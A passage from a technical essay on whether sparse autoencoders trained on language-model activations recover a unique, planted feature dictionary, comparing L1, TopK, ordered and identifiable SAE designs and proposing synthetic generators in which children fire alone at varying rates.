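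Runs can agree perfectly on a dictionary that differs from the planted one. For the parent and child at constant strength, the absorbed pair has the lowest L1, so every well-trained SAE with an L1 penalty should find it and score 0.85. High consistency may even be a sign that the penalty favors a particular dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared several SAE designs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent unstable if at most 5% of other runs contained a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. With just over 60 latents active per input, only 0.3% of latents were unstable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, compared with about 10% in TopK SAEs. The L1 penalty favors one dictionary among some that TopK treats as equally good, but the one it favors may not be the planted one.

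When runs give different results and miss the planted basis, the experimenter has to find out whether those results are equivalent answers. Gerasimov and colleagues think that runs on GPT-2 often find different but equivalent answers. In their main experiment, with 96 TopK runs, the unstable latents of different runs spanned similar subspaces, as if each run had found different axes for the same subspace. But the effective dimension of these subspaces was about 60% of the dimension of the whole space. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60%, so the similarity is less striking than it would be for two-dimensional subspaces.

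Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with a generator that plants 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, and activates eight at a time with strength 1. Across runs, latents for the other 80 features almost always reappeared, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. They conclude that SAEs can recover such features as a subspace but not individually.

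The data are less ambiguous than this suggests, because about a third of inputs contain exactly one of the 20 features and so carry information about its direction. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 directions by clustering inputs on which a single unstable latent fired.

Different choices of axes would not produce a figure as low as 25% either. Non-negative latents that cover a whole plane come within 45 degrees of at least half the directions in it, so at a threshold of 0.7 they should match at least half the time. So many of these latents probably point partly out of the plane. Scoring only the plane would be too generous here, because the data contain information about the individual features that this score would ignore.

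### Changing the method

Some researchers try to design the SAE so that training leads to one answer. The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues puts its latents in a fixed sequence. Each training step keeps only the latents up to a randomly chosen cut-off and trains them to reconstruct the input without the rest. The earliest latents therefore have to learn the features that reduce the error most, which are the most common ones in their generator.

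The benefits were smaller on real activations. On Gemma 2 2B, the first thousand or so of 4,096 latents agreed better between runs than those of a comparable Matryoshka SAE, but average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower. Ordering also can't break every tie. In the small generator above, every axis in the plane of $p$ and $q$ reduces the error by the same amount.

Wang and colleagues warn that a badly chosen order can suppress equally valid bases. Even a well-chosen order may produce agreement only by convention. A convention helps people reuse descriptions of latents, but it doesn't make the chosen dictionary more correct than its equivalents. A testbed can use a convention as a criterion only if the planted basis also follows it.

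*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* takes a different approach and tries to meet the conditions of uniqueness theorems. It makes three changes to a TopK SAE:

- The SAE keeps the activations that are largest in absolute value, so they may be negative.
- A penalty discourages latents that are active together from being nearly linearly dependent.
- The encoder refines its estimate in five steps instead of computing it in one.

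The paper proves that two SAEs with small enough errors learn nearly the same directions and activations, up to order and sign, if their active latents are far enough from dependence and the activations are varied enough. Varied enough means, among other things, that no two latents always occur together. The condition on dependence applies only to combinations that occur in the data, so it is much easier to check than the spark condition.

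The paper also proves that a stable dictionary isn't enough. For example, if a dictionary contains $a$, $b$, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, either the first two latents or the last two can rebuild any vector in the plane. Two runs could learn all four directions, with a direction MCC of 1 between them, and still activate different latents on the same input. A consistency check therefore needs to compare activations as well as directions.

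On synthetic data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, agreement between runs rose from 0.61 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.94 with negative activations allowed, and to 0.999 with all three changes. Much of the first gain probably came from the generator's activations being negative as often as positive, since an SAE limited to non-negative activations would have needed two latents for each feature but had only one. The SAE with all three changes also reconstructed the data almost exactly, so its runs had very likely found the planted basis.

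On Pythia-160M, the full method had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions tested but also the lowest agreement between runs (0.797, against 0.813 for TopK). Allowing negative activations without the other changes gave the highest agreement, 0.873. The paper concludes that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. The result could also be explained by activations that don't meet the theorem's conditions, in which case no optimiser would make the runs agree.

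### Changing the generator

It is often easier to design the data so that other answers don't tie with the planted one. Varying the features' strengths rules out alternatives that depend on constant strengths. If parent features are sometimes very weak, non-negative latents can't tilt the child directions towards the parents. The child directions can still tilt away from the parents, so a criterion based only on L0 doesn't determine them.

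When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the variation in strengths on *SynthSAEBench*, direction MCC rose but F1 fell for every design. They explain that varied strengths make directions easier to find, while weak firings get lost in the interference from other features. Direction MCC may also have risen because weaker parents leave fewer equivalent directions for their children.

Letting a child fire alone makes its direction unique under an L0 criterion. An input that contains only $b$ lies exactly along $b$, so a tilted child latent can reconstruct it only in combination with the parent's latent. But the planted basis's advantage in L0 can be small. If $b$ also fires alone on 1% of inputs in the small generator, the average L0 is 0.66 for the planted basis and 0.67 for any tilted version. If it fires alone on 5%, the averages are 0.70 and 0.75. The planted basis is unique in both cases,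 but the pressure on an SAE to find it is much stronger in the second. An experimenter should therefore report how much worse the best alternative basis is, as well as whether the planted basis is unique.

The plane of $p$ and $q$ is harder to fix in this way. If the two axes fired independently, their directions would be identifiable, but the generator would no longer contain a two-dimensional feature. An experimenter who wants to study such features should keep the plane and score whether a method recovers the plane as a whole.

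Changing a generator to make its answer unique may make it less like real models. A golden retriever is always a dog, so a generator in which "golden retriever" fires without "dog" seems to leave out the structure that makes SAEs fail. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso include this structure in their benchmark, but acknowledge that nobody knows how much hierarchy or correlation real features have, or what other properties a generator may lack.

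The case for synthetic benchmarks is that failure under controlled conditions predicts failure on real models. This argument works best when the generator has a unique answer, because a method that misses a direction the data don't determine hasn't failed. It is also unclear whether strict hierarchies are realistic. Even if one concept always implies a broader one in the world, a network may not activate both features every time.

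The best reply to the objection is to use a series of generators in which children fire alone on 0%, 1%, 5% and 10% of inputs, with everything else kept as similar as possible. At 0%, only the part of each child's direction perpendicular to its parent's should count. At the other settings the whole direction should count, and the scores will show how often a child must fire alone before the method finds that direction. A method that needs 10% will probably do poorly on real networks if such exceptions are rare there. If a method succeeds at 1%, its result depends much less on how realistic the generator is.
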